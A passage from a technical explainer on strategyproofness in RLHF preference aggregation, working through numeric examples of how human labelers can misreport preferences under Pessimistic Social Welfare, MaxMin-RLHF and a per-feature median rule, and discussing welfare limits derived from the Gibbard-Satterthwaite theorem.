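Pessimism doesn't protect against lying, because the subtracted term depends on which responses a labeler compared, not on how they labeled them. Zhong and colleagues state that their analysis assumes non-strategic feedback.

### MaxMin-RLHF

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the utility of the group of labelers that gets the least from the policy, without assuming that the developer knows who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a rough reward model for each. An algorithm assigns every labeler to the reward model that makes their labels most probable, refits each model to the labels from the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated labelers in two groups, it sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Training the policy then alternates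 between finding the group that currently gets the lowest reward and adjusting the policy in that group's favor.

For one pair of groups, GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with the starting model's, judging by each group's preferences. The resulting model won 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. A model trained on a single reward, with ten times as many labelers from the first group as from the second, won 55% and 45% of the time, respectively. The simulated labelers followed their assigned preferences, so the experiment didn't test what happens when labelers lie.

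### A lie that works against both

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved with two small examples that neither method is strategyproof. They assume the developer has enough labels to recover every reported parameter exactly, and they omit the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Ruth and Omar, from the earlier example, have reward parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1) for detail and reassurance. Answer A now has features φ(A) = (½, ½), and answer B has φ(B) = (¾, 0). Ruth can label honestly or report (1, −1), as if she disliked reassurance.

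| Pessimistic Social Welfare | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's true utility | ½ | ¾ |
| Ruth's reported utility if she lies | 0 | ¾ |
| Omar's utility | ½ | 0 |
| Average if Ruth is honest | ½ | ⅜ |
| Average if Ruth lies | ¼ | ⅜ |

If Ruth is honest, the chatbot gives answer A, and she and Omar each get a utility of ½. If she lies, it gives B, which raises her utility to ¾ and lowers Omar's to zero. True welfare falls from ½ to ⅜, an approximation ratio of 0.75. To lie in this way, Ruth chooses B over A about 68% of the time instead of 56%.

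Using Nash welfare doesn't prevent this. Zhong and colleagues add a constant C to every reward to keep utilities positive. With honest labels, the product of the two utilities is (C + ½)² for A and C(C + ¾) for B, so A wins. If Ruth reports (1, −1), the product for A drops to C(C + ½), and B wins whatever C is.

For MaxMin-RLHF, the example treats each labeler as a separate group and replaces Omar with Lena, whose parameter is (½, ½).

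| MaxMin-RLHF | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's true utility | ½ | ¾ |
| Ruth's reported utility if she lies | 0 | ¾ |
| Lena's utility | ½ | ⅜ |
| Lowest if Ruth is honest | ½ | ⅜ |
| Lowest if Ruth lies | 0 | ⅜ |

Under MaxMin-RLHF, the same lie again switches the answer from A to B and raises Ruth's utility from ½ to ¾. But here average welfare also rises, from 0.50 to 0.56, because Ruth gains more than Lena loses. With honest labels, the method gives up some average welfare to protect the person with the lowest utility, and Ruth's lie removes that protection.

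This example assumes the chatbot always gives the same answer. If it can randomize, reporting (1, −1) makes it give B only 57% of the time, and Ruth gets 0.64. She would do better to report (0.4, 0). Her reported utility would then be 0.2 from A and 0.3 from B, below Lena's for both answers. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies trained for different preferences, describes the max-min objective as a weighted sum of rewards with the least favorable weights. With Ruth's report of (0.4, 0), all the weight goes to her, so the chatbot always gives her favorite answer.

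Ruth reports (0.4, 0) by labeling less consistently, marking B 52% of the time instead of 56%. So a labeler can gain by overstating their preferences when the developer maximizes the average, and by understating them when the developer maximizes the minimum. Understating works because MaxMin-RLHF compares how well off different people are, which labels don't reveal. Adding a constant to all of Ruth's rewards would leave her labels unchanged, so who counts as worst-off depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each person's rewards. Ruth would have less influence in a group of 30, because her labels would be a small part of the data used to fit the group's reward.

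Knowing who gave which label therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because both methods use a person's own labels to infer how strongly that person feels, and that estimate affects the policy. Separate fitting can even strengthen the incentive. When the labels of 100 equally active people are pooled, one person can change the share favoring a response by at most one percentage point. If the developer instead fits a separate reward for each person and averages the rewards, a labeler who reports a preference 20 times as strong has 20 times the influence.

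### One labeler against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a single strategic labeler can bring welfare close to zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare. This example applies their construction to eleven labelers and three features, with every reward parameter and feature vector limited to a length of at most 1. Ten labelers have the parameter (0.1, 0, 0), so they care mildly about the first feature. The eleventh, Vera, has (0, 1, 0) and cares only about the second. No labeler cares about the third. Answer A has features (0.99, 0, 0), and answer B has (0, 0.1, 0.995).

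Answer A gives each of the ten a utility of 0.099 and Vera nothing, for an average of 0.090. Answer B gives Vera 0.1 and the others nothing, for an average of 0.009. With honest labels, the chatbot gives A. But if Vera reports (0, 0, 1), her reported utility from B is 0.995, which raises B's average to 0.0905, just above A's 0.0900. The chatbot then gives B, and true welfare is about a tenth of what A would provide. Making B's second feature smaller than 0.1, and adjusting the other numbers to match, can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

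The proof mistakenly adds up the labelers' utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. In the example, the totals are 0.99 for A and 0.1 for B, so adding gives a suboptimality of 0.89, while the correct figure is 0.081. The proof overstates suboptimality by a factor of k, the number of labelers. The approximation ratio is unaffected because the factor cancels, so Vera's lie can still destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

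### What the extreme case depends on

Vera's lie could work without the irrelevant third feature, but the feature makes it easier. Without it, B's features would be (0, 0.1), and she could report roughly (−0.995, 0.0995), claiming to hate what the other ten like. This would almost cancel their combined utility from A, leaving A with a total of 0.005 against 0.010 for B. With the third feature, a report of length 0.71 is enough to make B win, because nobody else's preferences offset her claim about that feature. A language model has thousands of features, and most people probably don't care about many of them.

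Her lie also works under a limit on the parameter's length, since her false parameter is no longer than her true one. But it works only if the other ten care so little that one person can claim to care as much as all of them together. If each of them had the parameter (1, 0, 0), the total for A would be 9.9, and no lie within the length limit could make B win.

A more general bound follows from the limits on length, B for reward parameters and L for feature vectors. A lie changes the reported parameter by at most 2B, and the average features of two policies differ by at most 2L. One liar can therefore change the difference between two policies' average scores by at most 4BL/k, and can't reduce average welfare by more than that if the developer recovers the reported parameters exactly. If B = L = 1 and k = 1,000 labelers, the loss is at most 0.004. A single liar can destroy most of the achievable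 welfare only when that welfare is very small. Without a limit on the parameter's length, one person could outweigh any number of others. The developer controls this limit, because a labeler who answers with perfect consistency makes the estimated parameter as long as the fitting procedure allows.

Vera gains only 0.1 from her lie, and her gain shrinks toward zero as the approximation ratio does, so she might not bother, especially if lying takes effort. But the example shows that a labeler with almost nothing to gain can greatly reduce welfare relative to the best achievable.

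A developer who doesn't want to pay labelers for honesty could rescale every fitted parameter to length 1, so that nobody gains by claiming to care more. This would stop Vera, because the other ten would then count fully, but not Ruth in the example with Omar. She could report (0.45, −0.89), which is about as long as her true parameter, and B would beat A by 0.17 to 0.14. Rescaling would also erase differences in how strongly people feel, which are why B won in the case of the 70% and the 30%.

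## The welfare limit on every strategyproof rule

Pooled fitting, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF can all give a labeler a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved a limit on how well any strategyproof rule can do in the worst case. By their Theorem 3.5, every strategyproof method with k labelers has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where a labeler's favorite response is worth 1. As a ratio, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare (Corollary 3.6), which is half with two labelers, 10% with ten and 0.1% with a thousand. More labels don't help, because the limit applies even if the developer knows every reported reward parameter exactly.

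### Turning an election into a labeling problem

The proof shows that a strategyproof labeling method with a better guarantee would yield a strategyproof, non-dictatorial voting rule for three or more candidates, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

Take an election with k voters and m candidates. The corresponding labeling problem has one prompt and m possible responses, one for each candidate. Each response has its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for the others, so a reward parameter lists what each response is worth to the labeler. Rewards are still linear, but labelers can rank the responses in any order.

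Each voter becomes a labeler whose favorite response is worth 1 and whose second choice is worth 1 − δ for some small δ. From the third choice on, the j-th choice is worth δ(m − j), which is almost nothing but keeps the rest of the ranking in order. The voting rule elects the candidate matching the response the labeling method would give. If a voter could get a better candidate by submitting a false ranking, the matching labeler could get a better response by labeling with a false parameter. So if the labeling method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too.

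Suppose a strategyproof method only ever gives one of two responses. If every labeler ranks those two third and fourth, welfare is close to zero, even though the labelers share a favorite that would have given each of them a utility of 1. A method with a reasonable welfare guarantee must therefore be able to give at least three responses, so it is a dictatorship by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

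The table shows what a dictatorship can cost ten labelers, with four responses and δ = 0.01.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the dictator | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the other nine | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.892 | 0.009 |

The system gives A, for an average of 0.10. Giving B would have left the dictator 0.01 worse off and raised the average to 0.999. As δ approaches zero, the suboptimality approaches 0.9 and the approximation ratio approaches 0.1, which are (k − 1)/k and 1/k for k = 10.

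The ratio is more robust than the suboptimality. The dictator's reward parameter has a length of about 1.41. If the developer limits parameters to a length of 1, all the utilities shrink by about 29% and the suboptimality falls to 0.64, but the ratio stays the same.

### Rules that use a lottery

Choosing the dictator at random would avoid most of this loss. If each of the ten labelers is equally likely to decide, the system gives B nine times out of ten and average welfare is 0.91. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, so the proof needs another theorem for them.

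Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a lottery over candidates, and proved that every strategyproof one is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule lets only one voter affect the outcome, and a duple rule always picks the winner from a fixed pair of candidates. One such mixture flips a coin. On heads it elects a randomly chosen voter's favorite, and on tails it holds a majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to ballots other than rankings, provided each voter has a finite number of possible ballots.

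Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such mixtures can do badly by giving every labeler a different favorite but the same second choice. With ten labelers, this compromise is worth 0.99 on average, while each favorite is worth about 0.1. A rule that always picks somebody's favorite therefore gets about 0.1, however it chooses the person. A duple rule might have the compromise in its pair, so the proof includes many possible compromises. If there are 400, there must be at least one that the duple rules in the mixture choose no more than 0.5% of the time, and the proof makes that one everybody's second choice.

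This step contains an error. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the mixture as one of dictatorships and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, give the example of flipping a coin between one voter's top two candidates, which is strategyproof and unilateral but not a dictatorship. In the example with ten labelers, this rule picks the compromise half the time and gets an average of about 0.55, compared with 0.1.

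A construction that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use for elections repairs the step. Suppose each of the ten labelers has 99 favorites that nobody else likes, followed by the shared compromise. All 100 are worth nearly 1 to that labeler and everything else is worth nearly 0. If a unilateral rule gave the compromise a better chance than one of the 99 responses above it, the labeler in charge could gain by swapping the two in their report. The compromise is therefore no more likely than any of the 99, so its chance is at most 1%. Average welfare is then at most about 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.11, and it approaches 0.1 as the number of favorites grows. (This assumes that the rule treats all responses alike. A developer can ensure that by shuffling their names at random, which never makes the worst case worse.)

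The repaired proof covers only lotteries that depend on rankings, but a developer who fits rewards also learns how strongly people feel. Gibbard's 1978 theorem doesn't cover lotteries that use this information, because a reward parameter can take infinitely many values. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen noted that nobody had described all the strategyproof rules that use strength of preference, and Wojtowicz and colleagues still list the problem as open in 2026. So the (k − 1)/k figure lacks a complete proof for these lotteries.

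The 1/k ratio does hold for them, by a simpler argument adapted from *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019). Suppose ten labelers have ten different favorite responses and care about almost nothing else. In any lottery the rule produces, at least one labeler's favorite has at most a 10% chance. Now suppose that favorite is worth 1 to that labeler, and the other nine labelers' rewards are a thousandth as large. The best policy always gives that favorite, but to find it, the rule would have to depend on the size of people's rewards. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies they prefer, so anyone could claim larger rewards if that helped them. A strategyproof rule therefore can't depend on overall size, except perhaps in breaking ties, and it gets only about 10% of the best welfare.

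Lee's version assumes that the rule uses only rankings, but the argument requires only that the rule ignore overall size. The argument still doesn't support the (k − 1)/k figure, because the best achievable average in this example is 0.1 and the suboptimality is about 0.09.

### A lottery that reaches the limit

Random dictatorship picks one of the k labelers at random and uses the policy that labeler likes best. If no policy gives any labeler a negative utility, this rule always attains at least 1/k of the best achievable welfare. To prove this, let W* be the best achievable welfare, π* the policy that achieves it, and uᵢ(π*) labeler i's utility from that policy.

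- If the lottery picks labeler i, then i gets at least uᵢ(π*) and everyone else gets at least 0, so average welfare is at least uᵢ(π*)/k.
- Averaging over the k equally likely picks, expected welfare is at least (1/k) × [u₁(π*) + … + uₖ(π*)]/k = W*/k.

The bound is therefore tight when utilities are non-negative, because no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k and random dictatorship guarantees that much. When utilities can be negative, random dictatorship may achieve only an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare.

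### What the limit does and doesn't rule out

An early version of the paper's abstract stated that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the optimal policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues added "in the worst case" to the published abstract. The qualification is needed because the theorem shows only that, for every strategyproof rule, some set of preferences leads to a large loss. If all labelers want the same thing, for example, even a dictatorship achieves the best possible welfare.

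Real preferences may lead to much less welfare loss than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how random dictatorship would perform for real people who had made choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In each case, it would lose only a limited fraction of the best welfare. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, so 1/k is about 0.04%.

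The theorem also doesn't imply that manipulable rules produce low welfare when people label honestly. With enough honest labels, a developer who maximizes the average of separately fitted rewards achieves the best possible welfare. In the table above, that developer chooses B. If reported utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the labeler who prefers A can't change this, because even if they report a utility of 0 for B, B's total is still 9 and A's is 1. The manipulable rule therefore achieves the best possible welfare in this example, while a dictatorship loses 90% of it. The manipulable rule does badly in other examples, such as Vera's, where one lie destroyed most of the achievable welfare. A developer who expects few lies could reasonably prefer it.

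The welfare limit also depends on the number of possible responses, m. If utilities are non-negative, a developer can ignore the labels and pick a response uniformly at random, which guarantees an expected welfare of at least 1/m of the best possible. With a thousand labelers and four responses, this is 25%, compared with 0.1% for 1/k. The 1/k limit on lotteries therefore holds only when there are at least as many responses as labelers, while the limit on rules without chance requires only four responses.

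Better guarantees are possible if each person's favorite is worth 1 and their least favorite 0. For three options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give a rule that picks a voter at random, then chooses that voter's favorite 49% of the time and otherwise flips a coin between their top two. This rule is strategyproof and achieves more than 61% of the best possible welfare, however many people vote. When the number of options m is large, Lee gives a rule whose guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−2/3), and no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can improve on that rate when there are many voters. These results could help a developer who asks the public to choose between three versions of a refusal policy. They offer little for open-ended answers, because the number of possible responses is enormous.

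### Accepting a small incentive to lie

The theorem concerns exact strategyproofness, which is an even stricter demand when labels are limited and noisy. Consider two labelers who want the same things, one strongly and one weakly. Under a strategyproof rule, neither can gain by labeling like the other. Since they rank all policies in the same order, both ways of labeling must give them equally good results. As the weaker labeler's preferences approach indifference, that labeler's honest labels approach coin flips. The stronger labeler therefore does no better by labeling honestly than by flipping coins, and by strategyproofness can't do better by labeling dishonestly either.

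The same is true of someone who wants exactly the opposite. So under the BTL model with a finite number of labels, a rule is exactly strategyproof only if no labeler's preferences affect the policy's average features. Even a dictatorship is not exactly strategyproof, because a dictator with noisy labels would gain by exaggerating. The 1/k limit is therefore mainly of interest when the developer has so many labels that noise no longer matters. With fewer labels, any rule that responds to its labelers creates some incentive to lie.

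Allowing people a small incentive to misreport can make a large difference to welfare. Suppose the developer has recovered everyone's reported utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and chooses each response a with probability proportional to e^(βW(a)), where W(a) is the average reported utility of a. Computer scientists call this lottery the exponential mechanism. It is also the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce if W were the reward and the starting model gave every response equal probability.

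A single labeler can change W(a) by at most 1/k, so they can multiply the probability of any response by at most e^(2β/k). Since utilities are at most 1, no labeler can gain more than e^(2β/k) − 1 by lying. If all labelers report honestly, welfare is at most ln(m)/β below the maximum. A higher β reduces this shortfall but increases the possible gain from lying.

With 10,000 labelers, a million responses and β = 200, no labeler can gain more than 0.041 by lying, and the welfare shortfall is at most 0.069. With the same numbers, the construction with 99 favorites per labeler shows that no exactly strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than about 1% of the best welfare. This comparison depends on having many labelers, because with only ten, the same β would give no useful limit on the gain from lying.

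### Restricting preferences or policies

A developer can also keep exact strategyproofness, at least when labels are plentiful, by ruling out the cases the proof depends on. One way is to restrict preferences, as Moulin did by assuming they are single-peaked. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that linear preferences are a smaller class than those in the classical theorems, and so allow more strategyproof rules.

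Assuming linear rewards isn't enough on its own to remove the welfare limit, since the rewards in the proof are also linear. They can express every ranking because there are as many features as responses. Having fewer features rules out some rankings, but language models have thousands of features, so a developer can't assume that the rankings the proof relies on never arise.

Restricting the available policies can also help. If a system only chooses between two responses to each query, taking the majority's choice for each one gives nobody a reason to lie, though it can still lose a lot of welfare when the minority cares much more. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their rule on the assumption that a policy can set the average of every feature independently of the others. The election in the proof violates this assumption, because a system that gives one response more often must give the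 others less often.

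## Taking the median of separately fitted rewards

Averaging fitted rewards gives more influence to people who claim to care more. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead take the median for each feature separately, a rule they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. Like Pessimistic Social Welfare, it fits a reward parameter for each labeler and allows for the uncertainty in each fit. The rule is strategyproof if a policy can set every feature independently and the developer knows every reported parameter exactly. With a limited number of labels, people can still gain by exaggerating, and Kleine Buening and colleagues try to bound that gain.

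### A majority decision on each feature

Suppose three labelers judge a chatbot's answers on detail and reassurance, and the developer knows exactly which reward parameter each of them reports.

| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | −1 |
| Tomas | −1 | −3 |
| Ingrid | −2 | 4 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.33 | 0 |

Nadia wants more detail, but the median weight on detail is −1. Reporting 200 instead of 2 changes nothing, because −1 is still the middle value. She can move the median only by reporting a weight below −1, and that would move the median further from what she wants. The median weight on reassurance is negative, like her own, so she has no reason to change it. If the developer used the mean, she could report (4, −2) and change the mean to (0.33, −0.33). The chatbot would then give more detail and less reassurance, as she wants.

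The example depends on an assumption about policies called the hyperrectangle condition. Every policy produces some average amount of each feature over the prompts it receives. Under this condition, a policy can set each average anywhere between a lower and an upper limit, regardless of the others. With d features, the achievable averages therefore fill a d-dimensional box with sides parallel to the axes, which is a rectangle when d is 2.

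Suppose the limits are −1 and 1 for every feature. The policy with the highest reward under the median parameter sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Here it sets both features to −1. Only the sign matters, so median weights of −0.01 and −100 lead to the same policy. The median of an odd number of non-zero weights has the same sign as most of them, so a majority vote decides whether each feature is set to its maximum or minimum.

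Majority rule between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, so a labeler could gain by lying only if lying about one feature got them more of another. The condition rules this out, because no feature limits any other and a labeler's utility is the sum of what they get from each.

The number of labelers has to be odd, or the developer has to choose the median carefully. With an even number, the usual median is the midpoint of the two middle values, so a labeler can again gain by exaggerating. If two labelers have weights of 1 and −2, the midpoint is −0.5, and the labeler who wants more of the feature can raise it to 0.5 by reporting 3. Always taking the lower of the two middle values prevents this, and so does adding one of Moulin's fixed ballots.

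### From noisy labels to a policy

In practice, the developer sees only a limited number of noisy labels, so the full algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a reward parameter θ̂ᵢ to each labeler's own labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, as in Pessimistic Social Welfare.
3. Pick one parameter from every labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this in every possible way gives a set of possible medians.
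4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Each confidence set is an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. It contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ) ≤ f².

Here Σᵢ is a d × d matrix that measures how much each feature differed between the two responses in labeler i's comparisons, and which features tended to differ together. It is the average of xxᵀ over all n comparisons, where x is the vector of feature differences in one comparison. The ellipsoid's size f is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), which is large enough for all k ellipsoids to contain the reported parameters with probability at least 1 − δ.

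An example with a single feature shows what pessimism does. Suppose the estimated weights on detail are 0.5 for Leo, 0.15 for Mira and −0.6 for Sam, each accurate to within 0.2. The lower ends of their ranges are 0.3, −0.05 and −0.8, with a median of −0.05. The upper ends are 0.7, 0.35 and −0.4, with a median of 0.35. The true median could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.35. Setting detail to 1 has a worst case of −0.05, and setting it to −1 has a worst case of −0.35. Setting it to 0 guarantees 0, so the algorithm chooses 0. With four times as many labels, each estimate would be accurate to within 0.1. If the estimates themselves stayed the same, the true median would lie between 0.05 and 0.25, and the algorithm would set detail to 1.

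### How much a labeler can gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives an upper limit on the gain from misreporting. They prove it in three cases, each with less information than the last.

In the simplest case, the developer knows every reported parameter exactly. Suppose Nadia wants more of a feature and reports honestly. If the median weight on that feature is positive, the feature is already at its upper limit, so she can't do better by lying. If the median is negative, most labelers reported negative weights, and nothing she reports can change the sign. The same argument works in reverse for features she wants less of, so honesty is always at least as good as lying.

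Next, suppose the developer knows Nadia's reported parameter but has only confidence sets for the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that she can't gain by influencing which of the possible medians counts as the worst. Whatever parameters the others have, any positive report on a feature she likes gives the median the same sign as an honest report would, and a negative report can only hurt her.

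Finally, suppose the developer has to estimate Mira's parameter too. Honesty is then no longer always best for her. Her weight on detail is 0.15, so she wants as much detail as possible, and Leo and Sam cancel each other out. But the developer's estimated range for her weight includes negative values, so the developer leaves detail at 0. If she labels as though her weight were 0.5, the range becomes 0.3 to 0.7, the developer sets detail to 1, and she gains 0.15. Exaggerating moves the whole range away from zero because its width depends on which pairs she compared, not on how she labeled them.

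She can't gain much in this way, because the sign of a weight is in doubt only when the weight is small compared with the uncertainty. According to Theorem 4.1, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The factor κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the possible policies. The constant depends on how large rewards can be, because it is harder to infer the size of a preference from labels when the labeler answers with almost perfect consistency. The constant includes a factor of 2 + e^(BL) + e^(−BL), where B is the maximum length of a reward parameter and L is the maximum length of a feature vector. This factor is about 5 if BL is 1 and about 57 if BL is 4.

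### A gap in the proof

The proof of the second case has a gap, at least in the preprint. The hyperrectangle condition separates the features in the policy but not in the confidence sets. A tilted ellipsoid links a person's weight on one feature to their weight on another, and a labeler can exploit that link.

Suppose Nadia, whose parameter is (2, −1), labels alongside Pavel and Quinn, whose estimated parameters are (1, 0) and (3, 3). If Nadia is honest, the median weight on detail is her own 2 and the median weight on reassurance is Pavel's 0. Pavel's true weight on reassurance might be slightly positive or negative, so the algorithm sets detail to 1 and leaves reassurance at 0, which gives Nadia a utility of 2.

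Now suppose Nadia reports (0.5, −1), understating how much she likes detail. Both median weights are then Pavel's, so the worst case depends only on his confidence set. Suppose also that in the pairs he compared, the more detailed response was usually less reassuring, with a correlation of −0.8 between the differences in detail and reassurance. Errors in his two estimated weights then tend to go in the same direction, so if he likes detail less than the developer thinks, he probably likes reassurance less too. The policy with the best worst case hedges against that error by cutting reassurance. It sets detail to 1 and reassurance to −0.8, which raises Nadia's utility to 2.8.

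More labels don't remove this gain. They shrink Pavel's ellipsoid without changing its shape, and the −0.8 depends only on the shape as long as his estimated weight on reassurance is close to zero relative to the ellipsoid's size, as we would expect if he doesn't care about reassurance. Under Theorem 4.1, the possible gain would shrink to zero as labels accumulate, so the theorem can't be right for tilted ellipsoids.

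A small change to the algorithm makes all three cases of the proof hold. If the developer uses a separate interval for each weight, as in Mira's example, each feature has its own range of possible medians, and nobody can use one feature to influence another. An honest labeler then loses something only on features where their own interval contains zero, and their true weight on those features is no larger than the width of the interval. These losses add up to at most √d times the bound in Theorem 4.1, apart from the constant. The change also avoids a mistake in the third case, where the preprint's proof treats the chosen policy as the best one for the labeler's own worst-case reward, although the algorithm optimizes for the median's worst-case reward.

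### Why the comparisons must cover every policy

The coverage factor κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all policies, where z is the policy's average feature vector. If features vary independently across the comparisons, √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) is the square root of the sum of (zⱼ/sⱼ)² over all features j, where sⱼ is the typical difference in feature j between the two responses in a pair.

Suppose the two responses Nadia sees typically differ by 0.5 in detail but only by 0.1 in reassurance. A policy that sets both features to 1 has the highest possible value, √(4 + 100), so κ is about 10.2. If the pairs differed by 0.5 in both features, κ would be √8, or about 2.8, which would reduce the bound as much as collecting 13 times as many labels. Nadia can't affect κ, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

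Guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons usually require good coverage only of the best policy. If that policy sets detail to 1 and reassurance to 0, its coverage value here is only 2, and Nadia's labels are informative enough to identify it. But strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other labelers report. If they split evenly on reassurance, Nadia's weight on it would decide the outcome. Her labels reveal very little about that weight, so she would have a reason to exaggerate it. Since the others' reports could lead to almost any policy, the proof uses the one that Nadia's comparisons cover worst.

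A weaker guarantee needs less coverage. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if honesty only has to be an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains much by lying when everyone else is honest, it is enough to cover the policy that honest labels produce. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a paper on population-proportional alignment, describes strict strategyproofness as typically too restrictive and instead bounds how much groups of labelers can gain in equilibrium. Under an equilibrium guarantee, however, a labeler who expects others to lie may no longer have a reason to be honest.

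Because the bound is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many labels. This assumes that the comparisons vary in every feature. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) observes that such strict coverage often fails in practice, which makes it impossible to recover the true reward parameter exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the variation in every feature. This keeps κ finite but enlarges the confidence sets by an amount that more labels don't remove. For a feature that never varied, the resulting bound is as large as the greatest weight anyone could place on that feature.

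The number of features matters even more. Suppose every response is worth between −1 and 1 to each person. Even with perfectly designed comparisons and a constant of 1, the bound is then at least d/(4√n) times the largest possible gain from lying. Llama-2-7B represents each response with 4,096 numbers in its final layer. With that many features, the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible gain until each labeler has made about a million comparisons. With 20 features, 2,500 comparisons could be enough to limit the gain to a tenth of the largest possible one. The factor of 5 in the constant makes both numbers of comparisons about 26 times larger. The true incentive to lie may be much smaller than the bound, but a developer who uses thousands of features can't rely on the theorem to show that it is.

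### When one feature comes at the expense of another

The guarantee also fails if policies can't set features independently. In the earlier example with Ruth and Omar, the chatbot can choose only between answer A, with features (½, ½), and answer B, with features (¾, 0), so it can't increase reassurance without reducing detail.

| | Reward parameter | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
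| Hana | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Joel | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Petra | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Median if Hana is honest | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median if Hana reports (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

If Hana is honest, the chatbot gives A. If she claims not to care about reassurance, it gives B. She gains 0.05, and average welfare falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The lie helps her because less reassurance here also means more detail. Under the hyperrectangle condition, this lie could never help her, because she does like reassurance.

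The developer in this example knows every reported parameter exactly, so more labels wouldn't remove the gain from lying. The gain can also be larger. If the parameters are (1, 0.1) for Hana, (0.1, 1) for Joel and (0.1, 0) for Petra, the same lie raises Hana's utility from 0.55 to 0.75.

The hyperrectangle condition is very demanding for a language model because it requires a possible answer for every combination of high and low feature values, and some combinations may make no sense. For example, no answer is both very short and very thorough. If m features can vary in the answers to a prompt, the model needs at least 2^m possible answers to it. For 20 features, that is about a million, which a system that writes free text can easily produce. Averaging over many prompts doesn't make the condition easier to meet, because the averages form a hyperrectangle only if the options for each prompt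 do.

A system that chooses between two responses has only two answers per query, so each query can involve only one feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that the achievable impact vectors of such systems form a zonotope, a shape made by adding together line segments, one for each query. Each segment runs along the difference between the query's two responses. The shape is a box with sides along the axes only if every segment runs along an axis, so a single query that trades detail for reassurance is enough to cut off a corner.

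Reward models for chatbots often use the language model's final-layer embedding of the prompt and response as their features, not a short list of named qualities. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, uses such an embedding. Llama-2-7B's final layer has 4,096 numbers. For each to be high or low independently of the others on a given prompt, there would have to be at least 2^4096 possible answers, or about 10^1233. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which allows fewer than that many answers of 270 tokens. There are enough longer answers, but nothing suggests that they produce every combination of high and low values. It's safe to assume that ordinary embeddings don't satisfy the condition.

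Even with suitable features, ordinary RLHF would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because it penalizes drifting from the starting model. Without this penalty, only the sign of the median weight on each feature matters, but with it the size matters too. Suppose the starting model's answers have a detail of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the same for reassurance, independently of detail. All four combinations are possible, so the condition holds. Suppose also that the penalty is strong, which means a small β in the earlier formula π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)). With β = 0.1, the trained model moves only slightly toward the median's preferences, and it moves further for larger weights. If Nadia, Tomas and Ingrid report honestly, the median is (−1, −1) and both features average about −0.10. If Nadia reports a weight of −3 on reassurance instead of −1, the median weight on reassurance becomes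 −3 and average reassurance falls to −0.29, a gain of 0.19 for her.

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted classes of policies to future work. For now, the rule best suits a system with a few truly separate settings, such as whether a chatbot uses metric units and whether it greets the user by name. The developer of such a system may not need to fit rewards, because the rule uses little more than the sign of each weight. Asking people directly whether they want more or less of each feature and following the majority would give the same result with fewer questions.

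### Longer tasks, computation and experiments

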